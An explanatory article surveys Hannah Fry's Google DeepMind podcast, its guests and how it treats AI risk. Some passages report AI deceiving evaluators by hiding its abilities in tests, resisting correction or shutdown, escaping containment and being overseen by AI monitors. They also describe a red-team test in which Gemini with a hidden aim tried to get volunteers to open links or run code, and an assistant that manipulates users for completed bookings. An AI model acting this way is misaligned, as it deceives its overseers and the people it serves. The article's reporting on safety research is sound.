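# Hannah Fry's Google DeepMind podcast since 2022: topics, guests and the treatment of AI risk

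## The programme, its presenter and the company that commissions it

*Google DeepMind: The Podcast* is a series about artificial intelligence that the British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry has presented since 2019. Google DeepMind commissions the series, whose main subject is the laboratory's own researchers. The company began in London as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research teams, Google Brain, in 2023. Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot.

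Fry earned a doctorate in fluid dynamics at University College London and later became a professor there, working on the mathematics of cities. In January 2025 she moved to Cambridge as the university's first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics. She has presented science on BBC radio and television for about a decade. Her book *Hello World* (2018), about the algorithms that affect people's lives, came out the year before the podcast began. In 2026 the International Mathematical Union gave her the Leelavati Award, its prize for public outreach.

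Several terms recur throughout the podcast. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do the full range of mental work people do. Guests set different thresholds for it, so two forecasts of AGI may refer to different things. A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then converse, write and reason in words. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as using software or browsing the web, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

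### From documentary to long interview

The first season ran for eight episodes in August and September 2019 and introduced the field through neuroscience, games, robots, medicine and ethics. Most of the speakers worked at DeepMind, though an eye doctor and two chess players came from outside. The season closed with an extended interview with Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive and co-founder.

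The second season, in early 2022, again consisted of produced documentaries, with Fry narrating between clips and a sound designer in the credits. The trailer advertised over 30 original interviews recorded over six months. The episode notes in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Google DeepMind* list between four and seven interviewees for each programme except the last, which has only Hassabis. The season covered AlphaFold, language models and AGI as a long-term aim.

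No new episodes followed for more than two years. When the podcast returned in August 2024, it was a filmed conversation, with a full version on YouTube. Fry now usually interviews one guest for 40 or 50 minutes. Listeners hear far more of one person's reasoning, and Fry can follow up an answer on the spot. But the earlier documentary format let her put several people side by side in one programme, while in a one-guest interview she is the only person in the room who might disagree with the guest.

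The table leaves out trailers. Its figures for 2022 to 2025 come mostly from MyPodcastData. The last episode of 2025 and all of 2026 come from Moon FM, whose newest entry is the episode of 24 November 2026. Play Podcasts also counts 14 episodes for 2025.

| Year | Episodes | Average length | Named guests from outside Google and its sister companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 35 minutes | 5 |
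| 2023 | 0 | – | – |
| 2024 | 13 | 46 minutes | 2 |
| 2025 | 14 | 44 minutes | none certain |
| 2026, to 24 November | 9 | 45 minutes | none certain |

The 2024 interviews covered chatbots, safety, ethics and regulation. In interviews since 2025, Fry and her guests have more often treated AGI as something to expect within years, and have asked how people might understand and oversee it.

Many of the newer episodes end with Fry's own brief reflections after the interview, which are the best place to look for her opinions. According to the published timecodes, her reflections after a 2024 interview on the ethics of AI assistants begin 77 seconds before the end. Those in a 2026 episode on weather forecasting last 40 seconds.

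### Who makes it, and who gets to speak

The credits on Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* end with the line "Commissioned by Google DeepMind", below the names of the series producer, Dan Hardoon, the editor, Rami Tzabar, and about a dozen others. In 2022 the credits listed only the company as commissioner. Since 2024 they have also listed Emma Yousif as "Commissioner & Producer", so the person who commissions the programme for the company also helps produce it.

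The Apple Podcasts listing for *Google DeepMind* names Fry as "creator" and Google DeepMind as the copyright holder. The blurb includes the promise "No hype. No spin". A longer version, carried by Metacast in spring 2025, also included the questions of how to create safe and capable models and whether AI was overhyped. Those questions no longer appear in the Apple listing, though little can be inferred from a shortened blurb.

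A brief search found no statement from Fry or Google DeepMind on whether the company pays her, how much, or who has the final say over edits. It also found no independent reviews of the podcast, only directory listings. A longer search might find more, but it is still odd that a programme with this presenter and these guests has drawn so little criticism of any kind, when newspapers regularly review her television work.

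Across the 45 episodes since 2022, the notes identify seven people from outside Google and its sister companies. Five were in the 2022 season: Charles Mowbray and Monique Wasuna of the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, John McGeehan of the University of Portsmouth, Meredith Palmer of Princeton and Niall Robinson of the UK Met Office. The other two, the Nobel laureates Paul Nurse and Jennifer Doudna, took audience questions at a science forum in November 2024.

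Insiders in this count include guests from Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, and Waymo, which makes driverless cars, because both belong to Google's parent, Alphabet. They also include academics who hold a post at Google DeepMind as well, such as Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. A few cases are unresolved. The notes give no affiliation for Fan Hui, the Go professional who joined the end of a 2025 episode, or for the two neuroscience researchers in the episode of 24 November 2026. The notes for three other 2026 episodes name no guest.

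All seven outsiders spoke about science or its applications, and none appeared as a critic of the company. The guests who came to discuss safety, ethics or governance were all Google DeepMind staff. Anca Dragan, who leads the company's work on AI safety and alignment, was the guest for the safety episode in August 2024. Nicklas Lundblad, its director of public policy, was the guest for the episode on regulation that December. Lundblad's job is to represent a company that the rules would bind, though he may well have been fair-minded about them.

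Fry can ask hard questions and press when an answer is poor, but as far as the episode notes show, she has not brought in anyone who has studied the same problem and thinks the company is getting it wrong. One such critic is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known voices on the dangers of advanced AI. The notes to a 2022 episode list his BBC lectures as further reading, but no episode's notes list him as a guest.

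The best reply to this is that Fry has repeated access to the people who build the systems, and interviews them on the record for most of an hour. She interviewed Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who popularised the term AGI, in 2022 and again in December 2025. Koray Kavukcuoglu, now Google's chief AI architect, spoke to her in 2019 and returned in November 2026. She interviewed Hassabis at length in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Few journalists have had such repeated access to any AI laboratory, and it lets listeners compare a guest's predictions with what happened. Fry also has a Cambridge chair and a broadcasting career that do not depend on the company, so she has more to lose from a soft interview than a staff presenter would.

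The podcast can reasonably be treated as a record of what senior people at Google DeepMind were willing to say in public, and when. It is less reliable for finding out whether they were right, because hardly anyone on it could contradict them with authority.

### What Fry says about AI risk elsewhere

Fry's other work offers a rough comparison, because different people commissioned it. *Hello World* is about algorithms already in use, and the podcast's notes twice recommend it as further reading, both times for an episode on ethics and fairness. Fry took up the longer-term worry in *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, a BBC programme inspired by Russell's lectures. According to GetPodcast's listing, she and the geneticist Adam Rutherford ask how anyone could build a superintelligent machine that acts in humanity's interests, and whether it would need a very long list of rules or broad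 moral principles.

Bloomberg launched *The Future with Hannah Fry*, which covers similar ground, in March 2023. The second run opened on 12 September 2024 with an episode called "Super Intelligence", according to epguides.tv's *The Future with Hannah Fry*. BBC Two showed the programmes much later and was still on the first series in June 2026. On 28 October, The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) reviewed an episode under a headline about whether AI could do to us what humans did to gorillas in zoos. Recall's *What Does the AI Boom Really Mean for Humanity?* (2024), a machine-made summary of the Bloomberg episode on superintelligence, starts from the common ancestor of humans and gorillas, so the two very probably describe the same episode, though no listing confirms it. If so, the episode's view of AI was two years old when BBC Two showed it in late October 2026.

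Russell does appear in this one. According to Recall's summary, he warns of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives that people do not share. He also fears that the money at stake will make safety a lower priority, and he wants regulation as strict as the rules for medicines. The programme then turns to harms that had already happened, including wrongful arrests after facial recognition software misidentified people. According to the summary, it ends with the view that the most advanced AI was closer to a spreadsheet than to a simple organism, and that the immediate risks were racial bias and fake news. Recall often doesn't identify the speaker, so this view may be Fry's or a guest's. It dates from September 2024, and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

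*AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, a three-part series that began on BBC Two on 23 February 2026, focuses on harms to particular people. The first film is about Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 to kill the Queen, after a chatbot companion encouraged him. The second is about deaths involving driverless cars, and the third is about algorithms in healthcare.

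The driverless-car film contrasts with the podcast, which had covered the same technology three months earlier with Vincent Vanhoucke of Waymo. For the BBC film, Fry met Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The Open University, whose academics advised on the series, published remarks in which Fry described sitting with people whose lives an algorithm's decision had ruined. She said this did more than add colour to the things she already studied: "it changes how they look."

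In the first film of the series, Justin Harrison, who sells software that imitates the dead, made a copy of Fry's voice. She had lost her father a few months before. The Irish Times' *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry* (2026) describes her as horrified by the idea at first, then in tears as she imagined a last conversation with him. Afterwards she was less hostile to it. In an interview about the series, BBC Science Focus' *'I don’t think it’s that weird'*, she said she could imagine such a tool helping in the most acute stage of grief, but she still disliked that it makes money from people at their most vulnerable.

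That interview is the fullest statement of her own views on AI risk outside the podcast. She is most scared of the loss of human connection, which she calls more "quietly dangerous" than something like self-driving cars. She thinks people who use a chatbot as a therapist after an argument will tend to come away convinced that only they were right. She now tells chatbots to push back when she is wrong.

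Agents worry her for a different reason. She thinks so much infrastructure depends on the internet that an agent could do catastrophic damage, such as by shutting down the power to Spain. Asked whether the bots will take over the world, she first jokes, "Not if I have anything to do with it!" She then describes a future of clean fusion energy, unlimited fresh water and cures for every disease, and says that this is "on the table" and also "as much a fantasy as AIs taking over". Taken literally, this implies that a takeover is possible too, though she doesn't say so.

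Fry advises the public to worry, because without worry "nothing's going to change". She is also fairly generous to the industry, saying that the companies know agents are a risk and are trying to design around it. She said this in a magazine interview that no AI company commissioned, so when she sounds equally mild on the podcast, Google DeepMind's commission is not necessarily the reason.

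## The 2022 season: AlphaFold, language models and AGI as a long-term aim

The nine documentaries came out between 25 January and 15 March 2022. They opened with DeepMind's best evidence, AlphaFold, which made the season's talk of AGI easier to take seriously. Hassabis often calls some scientific problems "root nodes" because solving one opens the way to solving many others, and AlphaFold was the first big example of such a solution.

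### AlphaFold and how biologists tested it

"A breakthrough unfolds" is about proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding a single protein's shape by experiment could take a year and cost around $100,000. So for fifty years researchers had tried to work out the shape from the sequence alone.

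AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence and gives a confidence score for each part of the chain. It begins by looking up related proteins in other species. If two places in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change to one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines these clues with what it has learned from known structures and refines the shape over several passes.

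The episode's central claim has support from outside DeepMind. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams predict the shapes without seeing the answers, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. The main score, from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of amino acids placed within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers treat about 90 as comparable with a laboratory result.

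As MyPodcastData reproduces them, the episode notes wrongly date the result to December 2019, when no round of the contest finished. An earlier AlphaFold won the round that ended in December 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won the next one, whose results came out on 30 November 2020. The *Nature* headline quoted in the same notes, "It will change everything", dates from that day. In *The future of intelligence*, his December 2025 interview with Fry, Hassabis also said the fifth anniversary of AlphaFold 2's announcement was just coming up.

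Fry interviewed Hassabis, AlphaFold team leader John Jumper and two of their colleagues about AlphaFold. Her three outside guests had uses for the system. Charles Mowbray and Monique Wasuna look for treatments for diseases that drug companies neglect, and John McGeehan works on enzymes that digest plastic. A protein's predicted shape can suggest where a drug might bind or which part of an enzyme to alter.

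But the people who use a tool aren't necessarily best placed to find its faults, and for those a listener could have turned to *Episode 1, Predicting protein structure*, a podcast that accompanied *Nature Methods*' choice of structure prediction as its method of the year for 2021. In it, Janet Thornton of the European Bioinformatics Institute and David Jones of University College London discussed what AlphaFold could and couldn't yet do. It predicted one fixed shape, for instance, while many proteins move as they work. It also predicted the chain's final shape but not how the chain gets there, which is what many biologists meant by "protein folding". Jumper, by then a Nobel laureate, returned to the DeepMind podcast in November 2025 for an episode on what scientists had done with AlphaFold since.

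### Language models, ten months before ChatGPT

"Speaking of intelligence" came out on the same day as the AlphaFold episode. Few listeners would have talked to a large language model at the time. In the episode, Fry and five DeepMind researchers, including Geoffrey Irving and Laura Weidinger, explored whether teaching language to a computer would be enough to produce AGI.

*Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, a 2020 paper on the episode's reading list, argues that the models of the time focused too closely on language itself. In people, language is part of a larger system for dealing with objects and situations, and the researchers thought machines would need something similar. The list also includes ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' remarks back into questions. Some people confided in it even though it understood nothing, which is a reason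 not to take fluent text as proof of a mind.

Nobody has since cleanly tested whether language alone is enough for intelligence, because developers went on to give their models images, sound and tools. The fourth episode, "Let's get physical", covered the related question of whether intelligence needs a body, as well as why robots are so hard to train and why some robot demonstrations are faked.

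On harms, the best guide to what these researchers had in mind is what they were publishing. Seven weeks earlier, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), in *Language modelling at scale*, had introduced DeepMind's own large model, Gopher, together with a discussion of its ethics. A longer paper from the same month, with Weidinger as first author, sorted 21 risks into six groups:

- discriminatory and toxic language
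- leaks of private or dangerous information
- false or misleading text
- deliberate misuse
- too much trust in a chatbot that seems human
- damage to jobs, fair access and the environment

All of these concern a model's output, how people use the model, or the resources needed to build and run it. The list doesn't include models that pursue aims of their own.

Even toxic text, perhaps the most obvious of these harms, was hard to fix. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also on the reading list, DeepMind researchers found that simple methods easily lowered a model's toxicity score on automatic tests, but also made the model worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

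Irving's work covered more than offensive language. He was leading DeepMind's scalable alignment team when Filan (2022) interviewed him that July for a specialist podcast, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. Scalable alignment means keeping human oversight workable once systems become too capable for people to check their answers directly. Two of the papers they discussed dealt with more immediate problems. In one, researchers used a language model to provoke harmful replies from another model. In the second, they taught a model to support its answers with verified quotes. So Fry had interviewed an alignment researcher as early as January 2022, in a programme that DeepMind presented as about language and its "ethical challenges".

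### Legg's forecast and the argument that reward is enough

The fifth episode, DeepMind's *The road to AGI* (2022), directly addresses whether AGI is possible and when it might come. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, a few years before Shane Legg arrived at it independently, though the episode notes credit Legg with coining it.

A listener posted excerpts from this episode and the final one on the forum LessWrong, under the title *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*. In them Legg recalls that ten or twelve years earlier the idea of AGI was "lunatic fringe". He says researchers rolled their eyes and walked away from him, and some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. He had long put the chance of AGI by about 2030 at 50-50 and still thought that reasonable, because the past ten years had brought amazing progress and another ten like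 them might be enough. But he added that if AGI didn't come in a decade, it might take "three decades or so". In December 2025 he gave even odds by 2028, but for what he calls minimal AGI, an agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people typically can.

The notes also recommend the definition of machine intelligence that Legg developed with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To measure it, they take the reward an agent can expect in each environment that a computer could simulate, multiply it by 2 to the power of minus K, and add up the results. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. By this definition, an agent can be extremely intelligent whether its goals are good or bad.

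David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, started from the same idea. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error and gets a reward for good results. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver and three colleagues argued that this could be enough for general intelligence. Their example was a squirrel whose only goal is to get enough food. In a complicated world, it has to recognise nuts, move well, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. If that is right, a strong enough learner with one reward would pick up perception, memory and social skill without engineers having to design each one separately.

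DeepMind's example for the episode was MuZero. Unlike the earlier program AlphaZero, MuZero starts without the rules of the games it plays. It turns the current position into an internal summary, then predicts which moves look promising, how the game will probably end and what reward the next move will bring. It uses those predictions to search ahead, chooses a move, and adjusts its network when the real game turns out differently. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and the Japanese game shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

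That is impressive, but every one of those games comes with a score. Four days before the episode, DeepMind announced that MuZero had cut the data needed for a set of YouTube videos by about 4%, and there too the engineers had a measure to improve. Raia Hadsell, the company's director of robotics, objected on the programme, asking "where do we get that reward from." She found it hard to imagine a single reward rich enough to drive all other learning.

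Fry put this to Silver, who thought it was not quite the right question. He said that in a complex enough environment, almost any reward might produce amazing abilities, and that it would be fine for some AIs to control satellites while others sailed boats or played chess. He added that he could not guarantee that powerful enough algorithms exist.

This answers Hadsell on ability, since many different rewards may well produce intelligence, but it makes the safety problem worse. The listener who posted the excerpts worried that Silver didn't seem to be thinking about misaligned AI at all. Someone replying to the post explained that this matters because, if nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain power and resources, the freedom to choose almost any reward is dangerous. Silver was talking about boats and chess, so it would be unfair to read a whole philosophy into his remark,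 but he was also describing a route to AGI.

### Fairness, and the other applications

"Fair for all", the eighth episode, dealt with bias, misuse and who is represented in AI development. The podcast had covered the subject before. The notes for a 2019 episode on ethics recommended ProPublica's investigation of software that predicts reoffending, and work by Joy Buolamwini, a researcher who tested commercial face analysis. ProPublica's reporters found that the software wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. Buolamwini and a colleague found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Both harms came from products already in use and researchers could measure them, so fairness was much easier to cover in a documentary than the behaviour of machines that did not yet exist.

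The other three episodes were mainly about uses and methods. "Better together" covered research on AIs that cooperate, touching on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons and the board game Diplomacy. In "AI for science", Fry met Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, and heard about DNA, nuclear energy, mathematics and wildlife in the Serengeti, according to Apple Podcasts. "Me, myself, and AI" covered synthetic voices for people who have lost their own, rain forecasts for the next hour and tactics for Liverpool Football Club.

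### Hassabis on AGI and a possible pause

The season closed with an extended interview, DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022). Hassabis told Fry he wouldn't be very surprised if AGI arrived "in the next decade or two". He expected gradual progress, then a middle zone where systems would start to feel "interesting and strange", and then a threshold. The signs he was watching for were a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, or a system that came up with its own problem to solve.

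Hassabis didn't think any system of the time had a feeling of sentience or awareness. The notes list a discussion of the "important role of consciousness", and one commenter on the LessWrong post recalled him saying that it would be best to avoid making sentient AI, at least at first, because of the ethical problems. He also told Fry about discussing the future of AI with Stephen Hawking, who had warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Hassabis passed on Hawking's parting message, but the notes don't give its wording.

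When Fry asked whether anyone could or should give an AI a moral compass, Hassabis preferred to call it a value system. He said any goal creates incentives, so designers have to decide what the system may not do and how it should weigh side effects against its main task. If the goal is to keep humans happy, for example, they have to decide which humans and what happiness is. He wanted help from philosophers, sociologists and psychologists. He briefly described the alignment problem fairly well, but offered no method for solving it.

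His best case was cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's, a new source of renewable energy, and then "radical abundance". Fry said it couldn't all be positive and asked what worried him when he lay awake at night. He insisted that the good outcome was very plausible. One of his biggest worries was what people would do with AI on the way to AGI. He left that to society and governments, though he didn't think society was ready.

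Fry then asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". "Potentially," Hassabis said. He thought that as the grey zone came closer, it might be best to stop improving the systems' performance and study them in minute detail, perhaps even proving things about them mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists to help, and compared them to the Avengers. He had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that this work was more pressing than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

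This was a striking statement for the head of an AI laboratory to make in 2022, but it was vague on the most important points. Commenters on the post asked whether he meant a pause by DeepMind alone or by everyone, how he could know that his warning signs would appear in time, and why the mathematicians should wait. Another doubted that Google would let DeepMind stop once serious money was at stake. That commenter was guessing about the company's internal politics, but Hassabis did run a subsidiary, so it was worth asking whether he had the authority to pause.

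### Which dangers Fry raised

In its press release for the season, DeepMind promised a look at what it takes to build AI "safely". On the DeepMind website, three of the nine one-line episode summaries mention AGI, and none mentions safety. The company's launch post, *DeepMind: The Podcast returns for Season 2* (Fildes, Yousif and colleagues, 2022), puts "difficult ethical questions" at the end of a long list of attractions and does not mention AGI. The first season was arguably more direct about safety. For a 2019 episode on robots, Fry interviewed Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, who both worked on AI safety.

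The dangers Fry herself raises in the posted passages are a machine without morals, a society that isn't ready and a company that may need to stop. Loss of control is only implied. She never asks Hassabis what would happen if a system worked against the people running it. When she asks about his fears, he talks about human misuse, and she moves on to whether society is ready. With Silver, she treats the choice of reward as a difficulty in building AGI but doesn't ask what a badly chosen reward might lead a system to do.

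Her question about the pause is the sharpest of these, because in it she contrasts Hassabis's own forecast with his admission that society wasn't prepared. But she helps him a little by restating his "decade or two" as a "20-year prediction". One listener chose these excerpts from edited programmes, and Fry may have pushed harder in parts that a producer cut. In April 2025 she did ask Silver the missing question, about a system that pursues its reward with fatal results.

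## The 2024 return: chatbots, safety, ethics and regulation

Fry's programme released no new episodes for 29 months, from 15 March 2022 to 14 August 2024. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within weeks millions of people had talked to a large language model. Google rushed out its own chatbot, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain under Hassabis. *DeepMind: The Podcast* returned under the name *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*. Hassabis had run a research subsidiary in 2022, but by 2024 he was responsible for Gemini, which competed with ChatGPT for users.

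Nine of that year's 13 episodes were mainly about research and products. According to Metacast's episode list, Fry talked to Douglas Eck about creativity, Jeff Dean about Gemini, Frederic Besse about agents that learn in video games, Pushmeet Kohli about science and Irina Jurenka about AI tutors. Raiza Martin and Steven Johnson discussed NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into an AI-generated podcast. Oriol Vinyals discussed Gemini 2.0, and Greg Wayne discussed Project Astra, a prototype assistant. A bonus episode from the science forum featured Hassabis, Jumper, Nurse and Doudna. The other four interviews dealt more directly with what could go wrong.

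### Hassabis on chatbots, open release and containment

Hassabis called chatbots "unreasonably effective" because they had learned so much from text alone. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped* reported that he was surprised that systems learning in such an abstract domain could infer things about the real world. A language model can usually tell you, for example, what will happen to a glass dropped on a stone floor. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis, Mallaby quotes what is evidently a longer version of the same explanation, in which the speaker had expected that feeding in fourteen trillion words would produce a pathetic result.

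In August 2024, Hassabis still thought AI lacked a lot. He said that it did not yet work as a digital assistant, and that nobody knew how to design a system that could come up with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or invent a game like Go. He expected the next generation of systems to be agents, which his company would build by "combining AlphaGo with Gemini". *Demis Hassabis* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a set of notes for an online forum of effective altruists, lists his main points with timestamps.

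He considered AI both overhyped and underrated. He thought start-ups and investors were chasing ideas that the technology couldn't yet support. That April, Sloan (2024) had reported a similar warning from him about "hype" and "grifting" in *Is AI the new crypto?*. But he thought people still underestimated AGI, and he wouldn't be surprised if it came in the next decade, whereas in 2022 he had said a "decade or two". Both opinions suit a large company that competes with start-ups and spends heavily on long-term research, though they may be right.

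Three weeks before the episode, Meta had let anyone download its largest Llama model. Hassabis explained why he wouldn't do that with the most capable systems. He thought openness had almost always been good for science, and Google had published the transformer, the design behind most large language models. But AGI would be useful to both researchers and criminals. He called open release "a one-way door" because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access if a criminal misuses it.

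He expected this to become dangerous in two to four years, or when systems acted more like agents. He suggested that laboratories release only models about a year behind the best, roughly as Google was doing with Gemma, its family of downloadable models. The delay gives researchers time to find out what a model can do and prepare defences. But if this year's best model can help someone make a weapon, it will still be able to do so when anyone can download it a year later.

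Asked whether anyone could contain an AGI, Hassabis said, "We don't know how to do that". He thought that ordinary security and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, would be good enough for the next systems but not for an AGI smarter than the people guarding it. He hoped to have better ideas by then, perhaps including AI systems that monitor the next version. Someone would then have to make sure that the monitor was reliable. This may be easier if the monitor is an older, weaker system that people have tested for longer, but it would have to catch a system cleverer than itself.

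Deception was the first dangerous ability Hassabis wanted people to test for. Safety tests rely on how a model behaves when questioned, so a model that can recognise a test and hide its abilities can pass all the others, making the results worthless. After deception, he would look for agency and the ability to copy itself. He had said much the same to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel earlier in the year. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, a post on LessWrong, includes the objection that people draw too sharp a line between deception and everything else. For example, a chatbot that flatters its user is already being slightly deceptive. If deception comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much to allow.

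Stein-Perlman thought Hassabis "reasonable" but was somewhat disappointed that he said little about risks and safety plans. Hassabis distinguished human misuse from an AI "going off the rails" and said the two need different solutions, but he didn't elaborate. Stein-Perlman also disliked Hassabis's patience about regulation. Hassabis wanted governments to strengthen existing rules in areas such as health and transport and to test the most advanced systems. He thought rules for those systems might make sense "in a couple years time", because AI rules written five years earlier would have covered something completely different. Stein-Perlman argued that governments could already license large training runs, prepare ways to order a pause, or make laboratories more open about dangerous capabilities.

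The interview partly answers the complaint about safety plans. Hassabis described releasing models in stages, where staff first try to break a model, then a small group uses it, and only then is it released to the public. He also wanted an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, for the last few years before AGI. But staged release is normal practice for software, and no government had agreed to a CERN for AI. In the passages Stein-Perlman noted, Hassabis named no test result that would make his company stop.

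His case for waiting on regulation is weaker. A licence can depend on how much computing power a developer uses, or on what a model does in tests, so the law needn't mention chatbots. Such thresholds also go out of date, but a regulator can revise them faster than a parliament can write a new law. In June 2026, when the couple of years were nearly up, Hassabis told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he wanted "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed", and that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the laboratories.

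### Dragan and the Frontier Safety Framework

Fry's interview with Anca Dragan, "AI Safety...Ok Doomer", came out two weeks after the one with Hassabis. The title combines "doomer", a mocking name for someone who expects AI to kill everyone, with "OK boomer", a phrase younger people use to dismiss the opinions of older ones. The joke may have attracted listeners who would have skipped a more serious programme about safety, but it also encourages them to find the worry a bit silly before anyone has discussed it. That is odd for a Google DeepMind podcast, because Hassabis and Legg had both signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

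The episode notes for Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024) are more serious and list three questions: whether AI can work for everyone, how to prevent existential threats (dangers to humanity's survival), and why alignment matters so much. Dragan's job covers a similar range. When the company set up her group in February 2024, the group's near-term work included preventing bad medical advice and bias, while other researchers in the group worked on the safety of AGI.

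Dragan came to alignment from robotics and is also a professor at Berkeley, where she has worked with Stuart Russell. She helped to develop one of his main ideas, that a machine should be unsure what people want. The two of them and two colleagues worked through a simple case, the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action and doesn't know whether its owner will like the result. Suppose it thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the owner:

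- If it goes ahead, it can expect (10 − 6) / 2 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the good action and switch the robot off to prevent the bad one, so it can expect (10 + 0) / 2 = 5.

The robot therefore does best by letting its owner control the switch. It has no reason to do so if it is certain what the owner wants, and less reason if the owner often judges badly. Nobody can simply write this uncertainty into a large language model, so the game illustrates the aim of alignment better than it shows how to achieve it in Gemini.

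For practical plans, the notes referred listeners to the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind had published three months earlier. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections. The 2024 version covered four areas: autonomous action, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research itself. In biology, a model would reach the level if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The company aimed to test its models each time the effective computing power behind them had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training after a model's main training). The tests were meant to give staff a warning before a model reached a critical level. Staff would then plan a response, such as guarding the model's files more closely against theft or restricting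 what users could do with it.

In 2022 Fry had asked Hassabis whether DeepMind might have to pause, and he had said "Potentially". The framework was more specific. If a model set off a warning before the protections were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or add other measures, such as more precise tests. Being able to choose other measures instead of a pause gives the company a lot of discretion. At the start of 2026 Google DeepMind was using a third version, from September 2025, which also covers harmful manipulation and models that might resist correction or shutdown.

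*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, also on the reading list, describes some early tests. In several of them, volunteers chatted with a Gemini model that had a hidden aim, such as getting them to open a suspicious link or run a piece of code. The researchers also tested the models' ability to hack, to spread without human help and to reason about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities in the first generation of Gemini, though they reported early warning signs. Those models were far weaker than the ones people use now, so the result is no longer reassuring.

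### Gabriel on whom an assistant should serve

Iason Gabriel taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations before he joined Google. He, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling had spent almost two years working out what would come after language models. They asked economists, sociologists, privacy researchers and others what their subjects would look like in a world with a million or a billion agents. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024) introduced the resulting paper, and Fry interviewed Gabriel about it in November 2024.

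In the paper, Gabriel and his colleagues treat alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. This is broader than the common description of alignment as getting an AI to do what its user wants. In their account, an assistant is misaligned if it unfairly favours one party at the expense of another. It might help its user exploit other people, for example, or restrict the user too much for the sake of some collective goal.

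Suppose a user asks an assistant for a good restaurant table on Saturday. Booking six tables and cancelling five at the last minute would be best for the user but bad for the restaurants and other diners. The developer may earn a commission at one of the six restaurants and want the assistant to recommend it. If training has rewarded the assistant for completed bookings, it may press the user to accept a table that nobody else wanted. Making the assistant obey the user would solve only some of these problems.

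Deciding what counts as unfair is the hard part. In earlier work, Gabriel argued for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. That is sensible, but the developer is one of the four parties and also trains the assistant, so in practice it decides how much weight each party gets unless an outsider can check.

Fry asked whether people should want to think of an AI as though it were human. Gabriel said it depended on the context. Ordinary speech makes an assistant easier to use, but he didn't want people to forget what they were talking to, and he said an AI should not pretend to be human. A chatbot that claims to be a person misleads its user, who can complain to the developer. Hassabis was worried about a model that misleads the developer by hiding its abilities in a test. Gabriel also wanted long-term relationships with assistants to be good for users'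 health and to leave them free to make their own decisions.

Fry then raised unequal access. Just as "you want to buy the car that will save your life" when choosing a driverless car, she said, people would want the assistant that gave them an advantage. Gabriel replied that assistants didn't have to compete in a chaotic market and that a coordinated system might work much better. Such a system could stop six assistants from competing for one table. But someone would have to run it and set its rules, and people who couldn't afford an assistant would still be excluded.

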